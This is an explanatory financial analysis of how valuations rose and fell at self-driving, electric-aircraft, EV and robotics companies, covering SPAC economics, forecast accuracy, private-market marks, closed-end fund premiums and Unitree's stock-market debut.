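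Growth has also become less steady. In September 2026 Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% more than in April. In the third quarter, rides there fell 3% from the previous quarter while the cars drove 18% more miles, and 47.9% of their miles were without a passenger. Hubbard (2026), who reports these figures in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or may be preparing to serve new areas.

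Waymo has safety problems too. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into construction zones. The regulator called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had offered freeway rides (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Three weeks later, investors were discussing valuing Waymo more highly than in February. Cruise had lost the regulator's trust and its permission to run any driverless car in California, while Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

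Waymo is also behind on expansion. In February it was planning for more than 20 additional cities in 2026, according to its *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). By the end of October it had expanded from six metropolitan areas to 15 cities.

### Why the backers stopped paying

None of these backers gave up because a test proved that cars couldn't drive themselves. Ford and Volkswagen lost patience with Argo while its cars were improving. GM's decision came 14 months after a safety incident. Uber kept its unit for almost three years after the death in Tempe, then gave it up to save money. Zoox and Embark had no rich parent company and couldn't raise enough from other investors.

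A budget decision can still reflect a judgment about the technology. If Argo's cars had been ready in 2021, as Ford had promised, Ford would have had revenue to offset its costs. Each year of delay added another year of engineers' salaries and postponed that revenue. The accidents also added costs and delays, because they led to more testing and more human drivers.

Ford funded Argo for less than six years, and GM funded Cruise for almost nine. Alphabet and Google had funded Waymo for 11 years when it opened its driverless service to the public, and for 17 when its valuation reached $126 billion. Waymo's engineers had a long head start, but its parent could also best afford to wait. Alphabet made $40.6 billion in operating income in the third quarter of 2026, after absorbing a $2.05 billion loss from the division that includes Waymo.

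Even Alphabet let outsiders invest in Waymo, partly to protect itself from the cost of self-driving cars, according to *Waymo Seeks More Than $15 Billion in Funding Round* (Ludlow, Gould and Frier). Alphabet lost $482 billion in market value the day after it published its third-quarter results. Hong describes this as shareholders punishing the company for how much it spends, though analysts attributed the fall to the search business. Under that kind of pressure, Alphabet might one day treat Waymo as GM treated Cruise.

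### Did Waymo's gain cover the others' losses?

In total dollars it did, at the February 2026 valuation. Waymo's four funding rounds brought in about $27 billion. Before the first of them, Alphabet was reported to be spending at least $1 billion a year (Marinova (2020), in *The autonomous vehicle war is very much a money war*). If it had spent $5 billion by then, investors have put in about $32 billion altogether, and their gain is

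$126 billion − $32 billion = $94 billion.

The losses are harder to add up. GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and Ford and Volkswagen wrote off about $4.6 billion on Argo, so those two companies cost their main backers roughly $15 billion. The total is much larger if it is measured from each company's highest valuation, or from its listing price if it listed. By that measure, the falls were about $30 billion for Cruise, $12 billion for Argo, $7 billion for Aurora, $5 billion for Embark, $3 billion for Uber's unit and $2 billion for Zoox. They add up to about $59 billion, though much of that was paper value rather than money anyone had invested.

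Waymo's gain exceeds both totals, but the margin depends on its current valuation. If that valuation fell by 28%, to $91 billion, the gain would only just cover the $59 billion that the other companies lost from their highest valuations. At a valuation of $47 billion, it would only just cover the $15 billion. In October 2024, when Waymo was worth about $45 billion and had taken in $16 billion, its gain was $29 billion, about half of the others' $59 billion loss.

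Most of Waymo's gain also belongs to Alphabet, which owned the whole company until 2020. An investor who had spread money across the sector would have done much worse. The next table shows what $100 invested in each company would have become.

| Company | Date of investment | Valuation | What $100 became |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | March 2020 | $30 billion | $300 |
| Aurora | February 2019 | $2.5 billion | $100 |
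| Zoox | July 2018 | $3.2 billion | $40 |
| Uber's unit | April 2019 | $7.25 billion | $25, in Aurora shares |
| Embark | November 2021 | $5.2 billion | $1 |
| Cruise | May 2019 | $19 billion | Close to nothing |
| Argo AI | July 2019 | $7 billion | Nothing |

The investor would have turned $700 into about $466, a loss of a third. This rough estimate accounts for the new shares Waymo has sold since 2020, assuming that its 2021 round was at about the same price as the first. It values Aurora at $4 a share and ignores liquidation preferences, which may have returned the whole $100 invested in Zoox.

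At Waymo's 2024 valuation, the investor would have lost almost 60%. At a valuation of $140 billion, the loss would be 29%. Waymo would have to be worth about $225 billion for the investor to break even.

Even investors who picked the winner, Waymo, in 2020 earned less than venture capitalists usually target, although they bought at a price 71% below the analysts' estimate. They tripled their money in six years, a return of about 20% a year. Surveyed venture capitalists required 31% on average to make up for their failed investments.

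### How good a guide is this to humanoid robots?

Waymo's $30 billion valuation in March 2020 is about $38 billion in 2025 dollars, almost exactly Figure's valuation in September 2025. In March 2020, Waymo had 11 years of work behind it and was seven months from opening its driverless service to the public. Figure, in September 2025, was three years old and had a few robots at one BMW plant. It would have to be worth well over $100 billion by 2031 for its 2025 investors to do as well as Waymo's first outside investors.

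The technical problem is similar too. Self-driving cars could handle most streets years before they could handle nearly all of them, and developers' launch dates slipped in the meantime. Figure's home robots failed 44% of their trials, so they seem far from that reliable. But they may not need to be perfect. Waymo's remote staff still help its cars about four times per 100 rides in California, by Hubbard's count, and the company can sell the rides anyway. A robot maker could also employ remote helpers, if each could look after many robots.

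Humanoid developers have an easier job than self-driving companies in some respects. A robotaxi has to be safe among strangers from its first trip, while a humanoid can start with one simple task in a fenced-off part of a factory, and some mistakes, such as dropping a towel, are harmless. Developers also don't need a regulator's approval for each new warehouse. These differences should let them earn some money much sooner than Waymo did. AI has also improved greatly since 2016, and models that learn from large amounts of human behaviour may shorten the wait.

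But early income from simple tasks won't support a valuation like Figure's, which depends on robots that can do many different jobs. That is a broader problem than driving. Robotaxi developers also knew what they were selling, because people were already paying for taxis, whereas nobody knows yet what a household will pay for a robot that tidies the living room.

The humanoid start-ups also lack a parent company like Alphabet, which kept funding Waymo between 2020 and 2024 while Waymo's valuation grew slowly and its losses continued. If Figure's robots are three years late, the company will have to persuade investors to fund those years, on top of the computing it has already promised to buy. Investors can refuse, as they did at Argo.

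## What happened to electric aircraft and other early listings?

Unlike most self-driving companies, which were private while their valuations rose, developers of electric aircraft and electric vehicles mostly went public early, with little or no revenue, so their market value is on record for every trading day. Many listed in 2020 and 2021 by merging with SPACs, as Nikola, Embark and Aurora did. By November 2026, the two leading American aircraft developers, Joby and Archer, still had no passenger service with their electric aircraft, and their shares traded at roughly half the merger price or less.

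### How does a SPAC work?

A SPAC starts with no business of its own. Its founder, called the sponsor, lists it on a stock exchange and sells shares at $10 each. The SPAC puts the money in a trust, and the sponsor then typically has two years to find a private company to merge with. If the sponsor fails, the SPAC returns the money with interest.

Buyers also get warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later, usually at $11.50. When the sponsor proposes a merger, shareholders can redeem their shares for their $10 plus interest and still keep the warrants. The first investors therefore risk almost nothing, and nearly all of them redeem or sell before the merger.

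The sponsor gets 20% of the SPAC's shares almost for free. It often also finds outside investors to buy shares at the time of the merger, which replaces some of the cash lost to redemptions. This purchase is called a PIPE (private investment in public equity).

*A Sober Look at SPACs* (Klausner, Ohlrogge and Ruan, 2021) covers all 47 SPACs that merged between January 2019 and June 2020. Shareholders in the median SPAC redeemed shares for 73% of the money it had raised. The table shows how redemptions at that rate affect a hypothetical SPAC that sells 20 million shares and gives its sponsor another 5 million.

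| Stage | Cash | Shares | Cash per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the SPAC lists | $200 million | 25 million | $8.00 |
| After shareholders redeem 73% | $54 million | 10.4 million | $5.19 |
| After outside investors add $50 million at $10 a share | $104 million | 15.4 million | $6.75 |
| After the SPAC pays its bankers $7 million | $97 million | 15.4 million | $6.30 |

Redemptions sharply reduce the cash behind each remaining share because the sponsor keeps all its free shares and the bankers usually keep their whole fee, however little cash is left. The warrants reduce the value of each share further. After all these costs, the median SPAC in the study brought only $5.70 in cash per share to its merger.

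The merger agreement still values each SPAC share at $10. The private company's owners can work out that the shares are worth less and ask for a higher valuation to compensate. If a SPAC has $5.70 per share and the owners pass on the entire shortfall, a company worth $1 billion will be valued at about $1.75 billion. A SPAC merger can therefore inflate a headline valuation even when everyone has the same kind of share.

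### Why did merger documents include long forecasts?

A company that lists in the ordinary way in the US rarely publishes revenue forecasts, because investors could sue if the forecasts turned out wrong. A 1995 law protects public companies from many such lawsuits, but not companies making their first sale of shares to the public. Lawyers argued that the protection applied to SPAC deals because they were mergers rather than first sales. The law never protected statements that a company knew to be false.

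This was a big attraction for pre-revenue companies because they could show investors a chart of their projected sales five years out.

Sponsors also had good reason to favor optimistic forecasts. The sponsor in the example gets nothing if the SPAC shuts down without a merger. If it merges with a poor company and the shares fall to $3, the sponsor's 5 million shares are still worth $15 million.

The SEC (2024) has since removed the legal protection for SPACs and requires companies to disclose the main assumptions behind their forecasts. The change came roughly three years after the boom peaked.

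### Joby, Archer, Lilium and Volocopter

All four companies were developing small electric air taxis that take off vertically, like helicopters. Joby and Archer are Californian, and Lilium and Volocopter were German. Volocopter is a useful comparison for the other three because it stayed private.

| Company | Valuation | Planned start of passenger service | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
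| Joby | $6.6 billion in its 2021 merger | 2024 | Worth about $5.3 billion; service planned for 2027 |
| Archer | $3.8 billion when it agreed to merge in 2021 | 2024 | Worth about $3.8 billion; service planned for 2027 |
| Lilium | $3.3 billion in its 2021 merger | 2024 | Closed after insolvency |
| Volocopter | About $1.9 billion in a 2022 funding round | 2024 | Under new owners after insolvency |

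Joby's merger brought it about $1.1 billion in cash. In its investor presentation, Joby forecast revenue of about $2 billion in 2026, so the $6.6 billion valuation was only a little over three times its expected sales for that year. *Joby Gains 4% on Revenue Beat and Raised Outlook* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Joby now expects 2026 revenue of $135 million to $140 million, about 7% of the original forecast.

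Even that revenue overstates Joby's progress on its original plan, because most of it comes from Blade, an air-travel business that Joby bought. Blade flew more than 44,000 passengers in the third quarter, but not in Joby's electric aircraft. Joby lost $212 million that quarter.

Joby is close to finishing its aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft in five stages, and Moadel reports that Joby had completed three and done 83% of its work on the fourth by the end of October 2026. Earlier in the year, Joby was still "on track" to start commercial flights by year's end, according to Aviation Week (*Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End*). In November, both Joby and Archer moved their first passenger flights to 2027 (AIN, *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027*, 2026). Dubai has finished two landing sites for Joby, but they can't open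 to passengers until regulators certify the aircraft and give the remaining approvals (Browning, *Dubai certifies second vertiport for Joby air taxi service*, 2026).

Archer, which Figure's Brett Adcock co-founded, had its valuation cut before it listed. In February 2021 it agreed to merge with a SPAC at a valuation of $3.8 billion. By July, investors had become less interested in SPACs, and a competitor, Wisk, had sued Archer over trade secrets. Archer and the SPAC lowered the valuation by $1 billion, or about a quarter, without a new funding round. They did so because the deal still depended on shareholders who could take their cash back. The merger closed in September.

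Archer is again worth about $3.8 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation CEO* (2026), but investors who bought at the merger price have lost money because the company has issued many new shares since 2021. Each share cost $3.90 in early November, 61% less than the $10 merger price. The same thing happened on a smaller scale at Joby, whose market value is 20% below its merger valuation while its shares are down almost half.

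Archer is further from carrying passengers than Joby. It had not yet completed a piloted transition, in which the aircraft switches from hovering to flying on its wings, but hoped to by the end of 2026 (24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation CEO sets year-end target for piloted transition flight* (2026)). It lost $274.6 million in the third quarter on revenue of $5.1 million (EconoTimes' *Archer Reports $274.6 Million Third-Quarter Loss on $5.1 Million Revenue* (2026)). Revenue beat analysts' expectations because Archer had begun delivering engines and battery packs to Anduril, a weapons maker (24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation Q3 2026* (2026)).

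Archer is also buying three businesses from Boeing, including Wisk, which it once faced in court, and the drone maker Insitu. Insitu should add more than $200 million of annual revenue, so investors who bought Archer's shares for its air taxis will soon own a company that gets most of its revenue from drones. Archer wants to use Insitu's revenue to offset the cost of developing its air taxi.

Lilium ran out of money in October 2024, after German politicians refused to guarantee a loan it needed. It had never flown its full-size jet with a pilot on board. A rescue by new investors fell through, and the company filed for insolvency a second time in February 2025. Archer later bought its patents for €18 million, less than 1% of Lilium's merger valuation.

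Volocopter planned to carry passengers at the 2024 Paris Olympics but didn't get certified in time. It filed for insolvency that December, and Diamond Aircraft bought the business for a reported €10 million. Volocopter's official valuation had stayed at about $1.9 billion for almost three years, while Lilium's share price fell month by month. The two companies failed within about two months of each other, so Lilium's listing let outsiders see the trouble earlier but didn't change the outcome.

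Joby survived partly because it could still find money. In the same month that Lilium ran out, Toyota promised Joby another $500 million.

### Electric vehicles and lidar

Companies making electric vehicles had an easier technical job, since other carmakers were already selling them, but their forecasts were no better. The table includes two vehicle makers and Luminar, which made lidar, a laser sensor that self-driving cars use to measure distances.

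| Company | Merger valuation | Forecast revenue | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid | $24 billion | $9.9 billion in 2024 | $0.8 billion |
| Arrival | $5.4 billion | About $14 billion in 2024 | None |
| Luminar | $3.4 billion | $837 million in 2025 | About $53 million in the first nine months |

Reviewers generally liked Lucid's luxury cars, but the company sold about 10,000 in 2024 instead of the 90,000 it had forecast. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, which owns most of Lucid, has kept it in business.

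Arrival, a British developer of electric vans, withdrew its long-term forecasts eight months after its merger, according to ProgramBusiness' *SPACs Are Missing Revenue and Earnings Targets*. Its main British businesses went into administration, a form of insolvency, in early 2024. Luminar filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Its sensors were in production cars, but carmakers bought far fewer than it had expected.

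Lordstown Motors, an American developer of electric pickup trucks, missed its projections for orders, production and revenue. Its chief executive and finance chief resigned, and its shares fell by two-thirds from their high, according to FTI Consulting's *Why Have SPAC Valuations Skyrocketed?*. The company went bankrupt in 2023. Many of its reported orders had been non-binding pre-orders, which also make up a large part of the orders that some humanoid robot companies report.

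### How accurate were SPAC forecasts?

These companies are notorious, so they may give too bleak a picture of early listings. *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) examined SPAC mergers over about twenty years. In 80% of them, the company gave at least one financial forecast, and the average forecast reached almost four years ahead. Companies met 35% of the revenue forecasts that were old enough to check.

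The 35% mostly measures short-term accuracy, because 102 of the 152 forecasts were for the first year. Companies met 42% of those, 21% of the forecasts for the second year, and one of ten for the third, according to the online appendix to *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*.

The median result was only 4% below the forecast, but revenue fell short by more than 10% in about 35% of cases and by more than half in 16%. Companies met only 18% of the forecasts in the top quarter for projected growth, and revenue in that group averaged 34% below forecast. A forecast of growth from no revenue to billions would be in that group.

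Most long forecasts were too recent to check, so Blankespoor and colleagues also compared them with other companies' actual revenue growth. The SPAC companies forecast average revenue growth of 116% a year, while companies that had recently listed in the ordinary way grew by 41% a year. To meet an average five-year forecast, a company would have had to grow faster than about 97% of those recently listed companies.

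The gap was far larger for companies with no revenue. 33 pre-revenue SPAC companies forecast an average of about $2.1 billion of revenue for their fifth year. Pre-revenue companies that listed in the ordinary way averaged about $43 million of revenue by then, and more than half had practically none. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because many pre-revenue companies that list in the ordinary way are drug developers, which often need more than five years to get a product approved. An aircraft maker could reasonably hope to sell something sooner, though none of the four above did.

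In *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?*, Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar (2023) studied 480 SPAC mergers announced between 2010 and mid-2022. Small private investors bought more shares when a company forecast faster growth, but the study found no robust evidence that professional investors did. Companies with more aggressive forecasts had worse share returns over the next year and were more likely to face lawsuits over misleading statements.

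The immediate effect on prices was modest, however. A company that forecast annual growth 100 percentage points higher could expect its shares to gain only about 2.9% more around the announcement. Dambra and colleagues also warn that they couldn't separate the effect of a forecast from other differences between companies. The forecasts probably helped attract buyers, but they don't seem to explain valuations in the billions.

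### Who made money from SPACs?

*SPACs* (Gahng, Ritter and Zhang, 2023) reports average returns for each group involved. The table's first row covers 458 SPACs that listed between 2010 and 2020, and the other rows cover those with enough history to measure.

| Group | Average return | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Investors in the SPAC's own listing | 23.9% a year | Until the merger or closure |
| Sponsors | 113% a year | About two and a half years |
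| Outside investors at the merger | 9.3% | One year after the merger |
| Owners of warrants | 72.2% | One year after the merger |
| Shareholders in the merged company | –11.3% | One year after the merger |

The stock market rose by 19.4% over the periods in the last row, so shareholders in the merged companies did about 31 percentage points worse than the market. Outside investors did better than the shareholders mainly because they paid an average of 20% less than the market price.

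Some of these averages overstate gains or losses. The average return on warrants came largely from very cheap ones, and it falls to 13.5% when warrants are weighted by price. Shareholders also lost less in total than the –11.3% average suggests, because they redeemed most of their shares before the worst mergers. Weighted by the cash they left in, their return was –3.0%. Gahng and colleagues expected sponsors and early investors to do much worse in later SPACs, because so many SPACs were competing for companies to merge with.

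Klausner and colleagues argue that the missing cash explains the shareholders' poor returns. Among their 47 SPACs, an extra dollar of cash per share before the merger was associated with roughly an extra dollar in the later share price, as one would expect if shareholders were paying for the free shares, the warrants and the fees. But differences in cash accounted for only 29% of the variation in share prices by November 2021, so other factors accounted for most of it.

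By November 2021, their shares had risen 16.8% on average, 64 percentage points less than the Nasdaq index.

### Interest rates and weak companies

The large losses came in 2022. A follow-up essay, *Was the SPAC Crash Predictable?*, examined 243 SPACs that merged between July 2020 and December 2021. By December 2022, their shares had fallen by an average of 62%, from about $10 to $3.85.

That year the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from almost zero to more than 4%. Higher rates hurt pre-revenue companies more than most, because their profits are so far away. Suppose an investor values a company only for what it will be worth in ten years. If the investor's required return goes from 10% to 14% a year, the value today changes by a factor of

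(1.10 ÷ 1.14)^10 ≈ 0.70.

The company loses 30% of its value without anything going wrong. If the payoff were only five years away, the loss would be 16%.

Comparing the SPAC companies with ordinary listings helps separate the effect of the SPAC from the general fall. The 480 companies that listed in the ordinary way over the same 18 months were down by an average of 36%, so the SPAC companies did 26 percentage points worse. Some of that gap could be due to bad timing, because companies that merged at the top of the market had further to fall. The SPAC companies trailed the Nasdaq by 44 points and the ordinary listings trailed it by 31, which narrows the gap to 13 points. Against an index of smaller American companies, the gap is 20 points.

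Companies that had never been involved with a SPAC therefore also fell, by more than half of the 62%. But interest rates can't fully explain SPACs' poor record, because the earlier 47 had already fallen far behind the market before rates rose.

Weaker companies may also have chosen SPACs because they couldn't have listed any other way. Gahng and colleagues found that companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue had worse returns after merging, and unprofitable ones worse still. They found a similar pattern among ordinary listings, so the poor returns may come largely from listing so early, whichever route a company takes.

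*Was the SPAC Crash Predictable?* makes the good point that weak companies don't explain why SPACs kept overpaying, since even a weak company can be a good investment at a low enough price. The missing cash helps explain the overpayment, because a SPAC that claims to have $10 per share but has only $6.40 is likely to get a bad deal. The sponsor, who earns nothing without a merger, also has little reason to walk away.

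Two companies that listed in the ordinary way suggest that avoiding SPACs would not have protected investors in these industries from losses. Rivian, which makes electric trucks, sold its first public shares at $78 in November 2021, when it had delivered fewer than 200 vehicles, and was soon worth more than $100 billion. By the end of 2022 its shares had fallen about three-quarters from that price, a larger fall than the average for companies that listed through SPACs.

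EHang, a Chinese maker of electric air taxis, listed at $12.50 a share in 2019. In 2023 it became the first such company to have its aircraft certified. Joby and Archer still don't have certified aircraft. Yet Moadel reports that EHang's shares traded at $3.78 in November 2026, after an accident in June made Chinese regulators more cautious about approving passenger flights and the company withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

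### Joby's recovery

If a falling share price showed that a technology didn't work, Joby's shares would have given three different answers in four years.

| Date | Joby's share price | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | $10 (merger price) | Test flights; service planned for 2024 |
| End of 2022 | About $3.35 | Licence to run an air taxi service with ordinary aircraft |
| October 2025 | $16.85 | Preparing the first aircraft for the FAA's final tests |
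| November 2026 | $5.24 | Most of the fourth stage of certification done; service planned for 2027 |

An investor who bought Joby shares at the end of 2022 and sold them in October 2025 made five times their money, although the company hadn't begun passenger service with its electric aircraft. The shares more than doubled in the six months to November 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2025). An investor who bought in October 2025 had lost 69% a year later, even though Joby was closer to certification than ever.

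The delay can explain only part of the second fall. Joby's shares were down 56% for the year on 6 November 2026 (Moadel, 2026, *Joby Is Still Down 56% in 2026*), four days before AIN reported that the company had postponed its first passenger flights to 2027. Investors may have expected the delay, but they had also lowered the price they would pay for a company that was losing money and issuing more shares.

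The recovery had a lasting effect because Joby used it to raise money. In October 2025 it sold new shares for $576 million after costs. It sold about 35 million shares at $16.85 each, and raising the same amount at the 2022 price would have taken more than 170 million. Even a mistakenly high share price can therefore improve a company's chances, as long as the company sells shares before investors notice the mistake.

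By September 2026 Joby had $2.2 billion in cash and short-term investments and was spending about $400 million every six months. At that rate its money could last nearly three years, well past its planned launch, whereas Lilium had run out of money before its first piloted flight.

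## What does a correction look like?

A correction is a large fall in what investors would pay for a company. Joby's was visible in its share price, but a private company's correction can go unrecorded for years. Nuro, a Californian developer of self-driving delivery vehicles, reached a valuation of $8.6 billion in November 2021. It then laid off staff twice and put off mass-producing its own vehicles. In April 2025 it sold new shares at a valuation of about $6 billion, 30% lower. Its official valuation had stayed at $8.6 billion for more than three years, so outsiders can't tell when its value fell. Over the same period, the shares of Aurora, a listed competitor, fell almost 90% and partly recovered.

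### Why private prices seldom fall in public

A private company's official price falls only if the company agrees to sell shares for less, and it has good reasons not to. A low price dilutes the existing owners more, makes employees' stock options worthless and may worry customers. Investors who already own shares would have to report a loss to their own backers.

A company in trouble usually tries to delay its next funding round. If it has $600 million in the bank and cuts its spending from $25 million a month to $15 million, its cash will last 40 months instead of 24. It can also borrow from its shareholders with a convertible note, a loan that later turns into shares at a price based on the next round. This brings in cash without requiring anyone to agree on a valuation now.

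A company that can't delay raising money may keep its old share price by offering new investors stronger protections, as SpaceX did in 2008. Meanwhile, the only sign of trouble may be a discount on resold shares, but few start-ups' shares trade often enough to show one.

Even a down round requires investors who still believe in the company, and Nuro had them.

### Licence-and-hire deals

Since 2024, large technology companies have rescued several AI start-ups by hiring their leaders and paying to license their technology. The start-up continues with its remaining staff. The table shows three of these deals, with payments as reported in the press.

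| Start-up | Deal | Last valuation | Money raised | Reported payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | $4 billion | $1.5 billion | $650 million |
| Adept | Amazon, June 2024 | At least $1 billion | $415 million | $330 million |
| Covariant | Amazon, August 2024 | $625 million | $222 million | Up to $400 million |

Inflection's chatbot, Pi, attracted far fewer users than ChatGPT. Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and paid the company 16% of its last valuation. Inflection's investors still reportedly got back between 1.1 and 1.5 times their money and kept their shares. Paying all of them that much would have taken about $1.8 billion, which is more than Microsoft paid, so Inflection must have used unspent cash or left out some investors, perhaps including Microsoft, which already owned shares.

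Investors in Adept, which was developing AI models that operate other software, reportedly got roughly their money back. Covariant, which made AI for warehouse robots, is the most similar of the three to today's robotics companies. Amazon hired three of its founders and about a quarter of its staff. Amazon reportedly paid more than Covariant had raised in total, enough to repay every investor in full, though Covariant hasn't published how it divided the money.

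Investors do well in these deals partly because they are paid first. If they have standard liquidation preferences, a start-up that raised $222 million at a $625 million valuation can lose almost two-thirds of its value before they lose anything. Employees who joined at the peak valuation and weren't hired by the buyer do worse.

But a liquidation preference may not apply automatically to a licensing deal. In the standard American contract, the preference covers a sale of the company or an exclusive licence of nearly everything the company owns. Microsoft's licence from Inflection and Amazon's from Covariant were non-exclusive, so investors in the two startups may have depended on the boards' willingness to pass the money on.

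Buyers also use this structure because hiring people and licensing software may attract less attention from competition regulators than a takeover. Britain's regulator still treated the Inflection deal as a merger, but cleared it.

A licence-and-hire deal can also be a success. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the technology of Character.AI, a chatbot company last valued at $1 billion, and to rehire its founders.

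### Closures

K-Scale Labs, a small Californian company, took orders for an open-source humanoid robot priced at about $9,000, but failed to raise more money and closed in November 2025. It promised to refund customers' deposits and released its designs for anyone to use. Its investors probably recovered very little, because those designs were the main thing it could have sold.

This also happens to companies that already have products. Rethink Robotics, which made the factory robots Baxter and Sawyer, had raised about $150 million when it closed in October 2018 after a planned sale fell through. The German company Hahn Group then bought its patents and trademarks for an undisclosed price. Anki had raised about $200 million and sold more than 1.5 million toy robots when it closed in spring 2019 because a funding round collapsed at the last minute.

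When a start-up shuts down, its valuation often falls from the last round's figure to almost nothing, with no down round in between. A start-up that needs new money every 18 months may have to shut down if one funding negotiation fails, even if its last valuation was its highest.

### How funds value the same company

American mutual funds publish quarterly estimates of what their shares in private companies are worth. A lower estimate can therefore be the first public sign that a start-up has lost value.

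In *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds*, Agarwal, Barber and colleagues collected these marks for 199 companies between 2010 and 2018. They compared funds that held the same class of share, so differences in contract terms couldn't explain differences in price. On average, fund managers left the price of a private holding unchanged in 46% of quarters, compared with 0.4% for listed shares.

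Fund managers also disagreed on price. The typical spread in their prices (the standard deviation divided by the average) was 9.6%, about what one would see if one fund reported $19 and another $22. In one case out of ten, it was more than 24.8%. Funds run by the same company almost always reported the same price, because a central committee usually sets it.

For example, funds run by Fidelity, Morgan Stanley and Thrivent apparently all bought the same Airbnb shares in April 2014 at $40.71. By December, Morgan Stanley's fund valued them at $50.41, while the other two still reported $40.71. The gaps between the three valuations grew over the next two years, until all three funds reported $105 when Airbnb sold new shares in September 2016.

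Fund companies can disagree about the value of the same private shares even when they share an adviser. Morningstar (2023) describes three fund companies that held Pinterest shares through the same outside manager. At one point in 2018, one valued the shares 25% higher than another did. Each of the three reported the highest price in at least one quarter.

These marks mostly lagged behind rising prices. Agarwal and colleagues counted 96 later funding rounds, in which the share price rose by 47% on average. Among funds whose marks were too low a year before a new round, the typical one reported a price 34% below what investors paid in that round. Only six of the 96 were down rounds, so the study provides little evidence about how quickly funds recognise a fall. Morningstar found that when listed shares dropped in early 2022, fund companies were slow to lower their valuations of private shares.

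Most stale marks probably come from managers not knowing much about the company. In the published version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues found that managers with larger private holdings or better access to information updated their prices more often. They also tested whether managers delay bad news to make their results look better, and found no support for it.

A stale mark can still hurt the fund's investors, who can normally cash out at the reported value any day. Suppose a fund reports $100 million of assets, including $10 million of shares in a start-up that are really worth $2 million. If half the investors leave at the reported value, they take $50 million in cash. The others are left with $42 million, so they lose 16% instead of the 8% that every investor would have lost if the fund had marked the shares down first.

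Firsthand Technology Value Fund valued its largest holding, the solar company SoloPower, at more than four times what it had paid. In December 2010, SoloPower sold new shares at the same price as in its previous round. The fund had assumed that the price would rise, so it cut its valuation by more than 70%, even though SoloPower's official price hadn't fallen.

Funds also tend to overvalue older shares. In *Do investors overvalue startups?*, Agarwal, Barber and others estimate that mutual funds value their junior shares, which rank behind newer ones, 43% above fair value.

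### Buying private shares through a listed fund

A closed-end fund has a fixed number of shares that trade on a stock exchange. Investors can't redeem their shares with the fund, so to leave they have to find a buyer. The share price can therefore move far from the fund's net asset value (NAV), the reported value of what it owns.

RoboStrategy, a fund that listed on Nasdaq in May 2026, owns stakes in private robotics companies including Figure, Apptronik and Dyna Robotics. Its shares peaked that month at $59, about eight times its net asset value (NAV) per share. By early October they had fallen to $27.34, still 2.4 times the latest NAV of $11.35 per share, according to Colliander (2026) in *Därför är det så svårt för vanliga sparare att tjäna på robotboomen*. If the fund held only Figure shares, valued at $39 billion for the whole company, investors paying 2.4 times NAV would be valuing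 Figure at about $94 billion.

This premium makes the fund a poor guide to what robotics companies are worth. Someone who bought in early July had lost about a quarter of their money by October because the premium shrank, even though the NAV rose by 27%. Dan Coatsworth of the investment platform AJ Bell attributes the premium to scarcity, since the public has few other ways to buy shares in these companies.

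The rising NAV is hard to interpret too. RoboStrategy (2026) reported that its NAV per share rose from $7.24 to $8.92 in about three weeks in June. Over the same period its net assets grew by $44.7 million. Dividing net assets by NAV per share shows that it also had about 1.2 million more shares, so the increase was

$44.7 million ÷ 1.2 million ≈ $37 per new share.

That is close to the fund's market price in early July. If RoboStrategy sold the new shares at about that price, the sale would explain the whole increase, even if none of its robotics companies had become more valuable.

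Destiny Tech100, a similar fund that owns shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, shows how quickly a premium can disappear. Its shares fell about 71% in four days in 2024. By 19 November 2026 they cost $24.26, 35% below NAV, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Destiny Tech100 (DXYZ) trading at a 35% discount to NAV* (2026). The article relies on a post by one investor, who also said that 40% of the fund was in cash.

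If those numbers are right, the discount on the fund's investments was much larger. For every $100 of NAV, a buyer paid $65 and got $40 of cash, so the other $60, in investments, cost only $25, a discount of 58%. Investors may not believe the marks, or they may dislike the fund's fees or expect it to spend the cash badly. Saba Capital, a hedge fund known for buying closed-end funds at a discount, bought $5.1 million of the shares on 24 November, according to Insidervault's *DXYZ insider trading*.

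Investors sometimes mark down these funds from the first day of trading. Robinhood's second venture fund sold its shares at $25 in August 2026 and opened at $22.50 (*Robinhood’s Second Venture BDC Lists at a Discount*, 2026), although nothing had happened overnight to the roughly 80 start-ups it held.

### Unitree's first weeks on the stock market

A robot maker's own listing is a better test because investors are pricing one company directly. Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, listed in Shanghai on 19 August 2026, selling about 40 million shares, a tenth of the company. Its revenue in the first half of the year was about 1.15 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges 629.44 pct on Shanghai market debut* (2026). The last column of the table compares its value with twice that revenue.

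| | Share price | Value of company | Multiple of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue price | 150.80 yuan | $9 billion | 27 |
| First trade | 1,100 yuan | $66 billion | 193 |
| First day's close | 845 yuan | $50 billion | 149 |
| A week later | 591.53 yuan | $35 billion | 104 |

By mid-September, Unitree's shares had fallen 53%, according to Financial News' *Unitree Share Price Crashed 53%* (2026). If that fall is measured from the peak, a share then cost about 517 yuan.

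Whether this was a correction depends on the starting point. Someone who bought at the first trade had lost about half their money within a month, but someone who bought at the issue price had more than tripled theirs. Private investors had reportedly valued Unitree at about 12 billion yuan in mid-2025, so even after the fall their shares were worth more than 15 times what they had paid.

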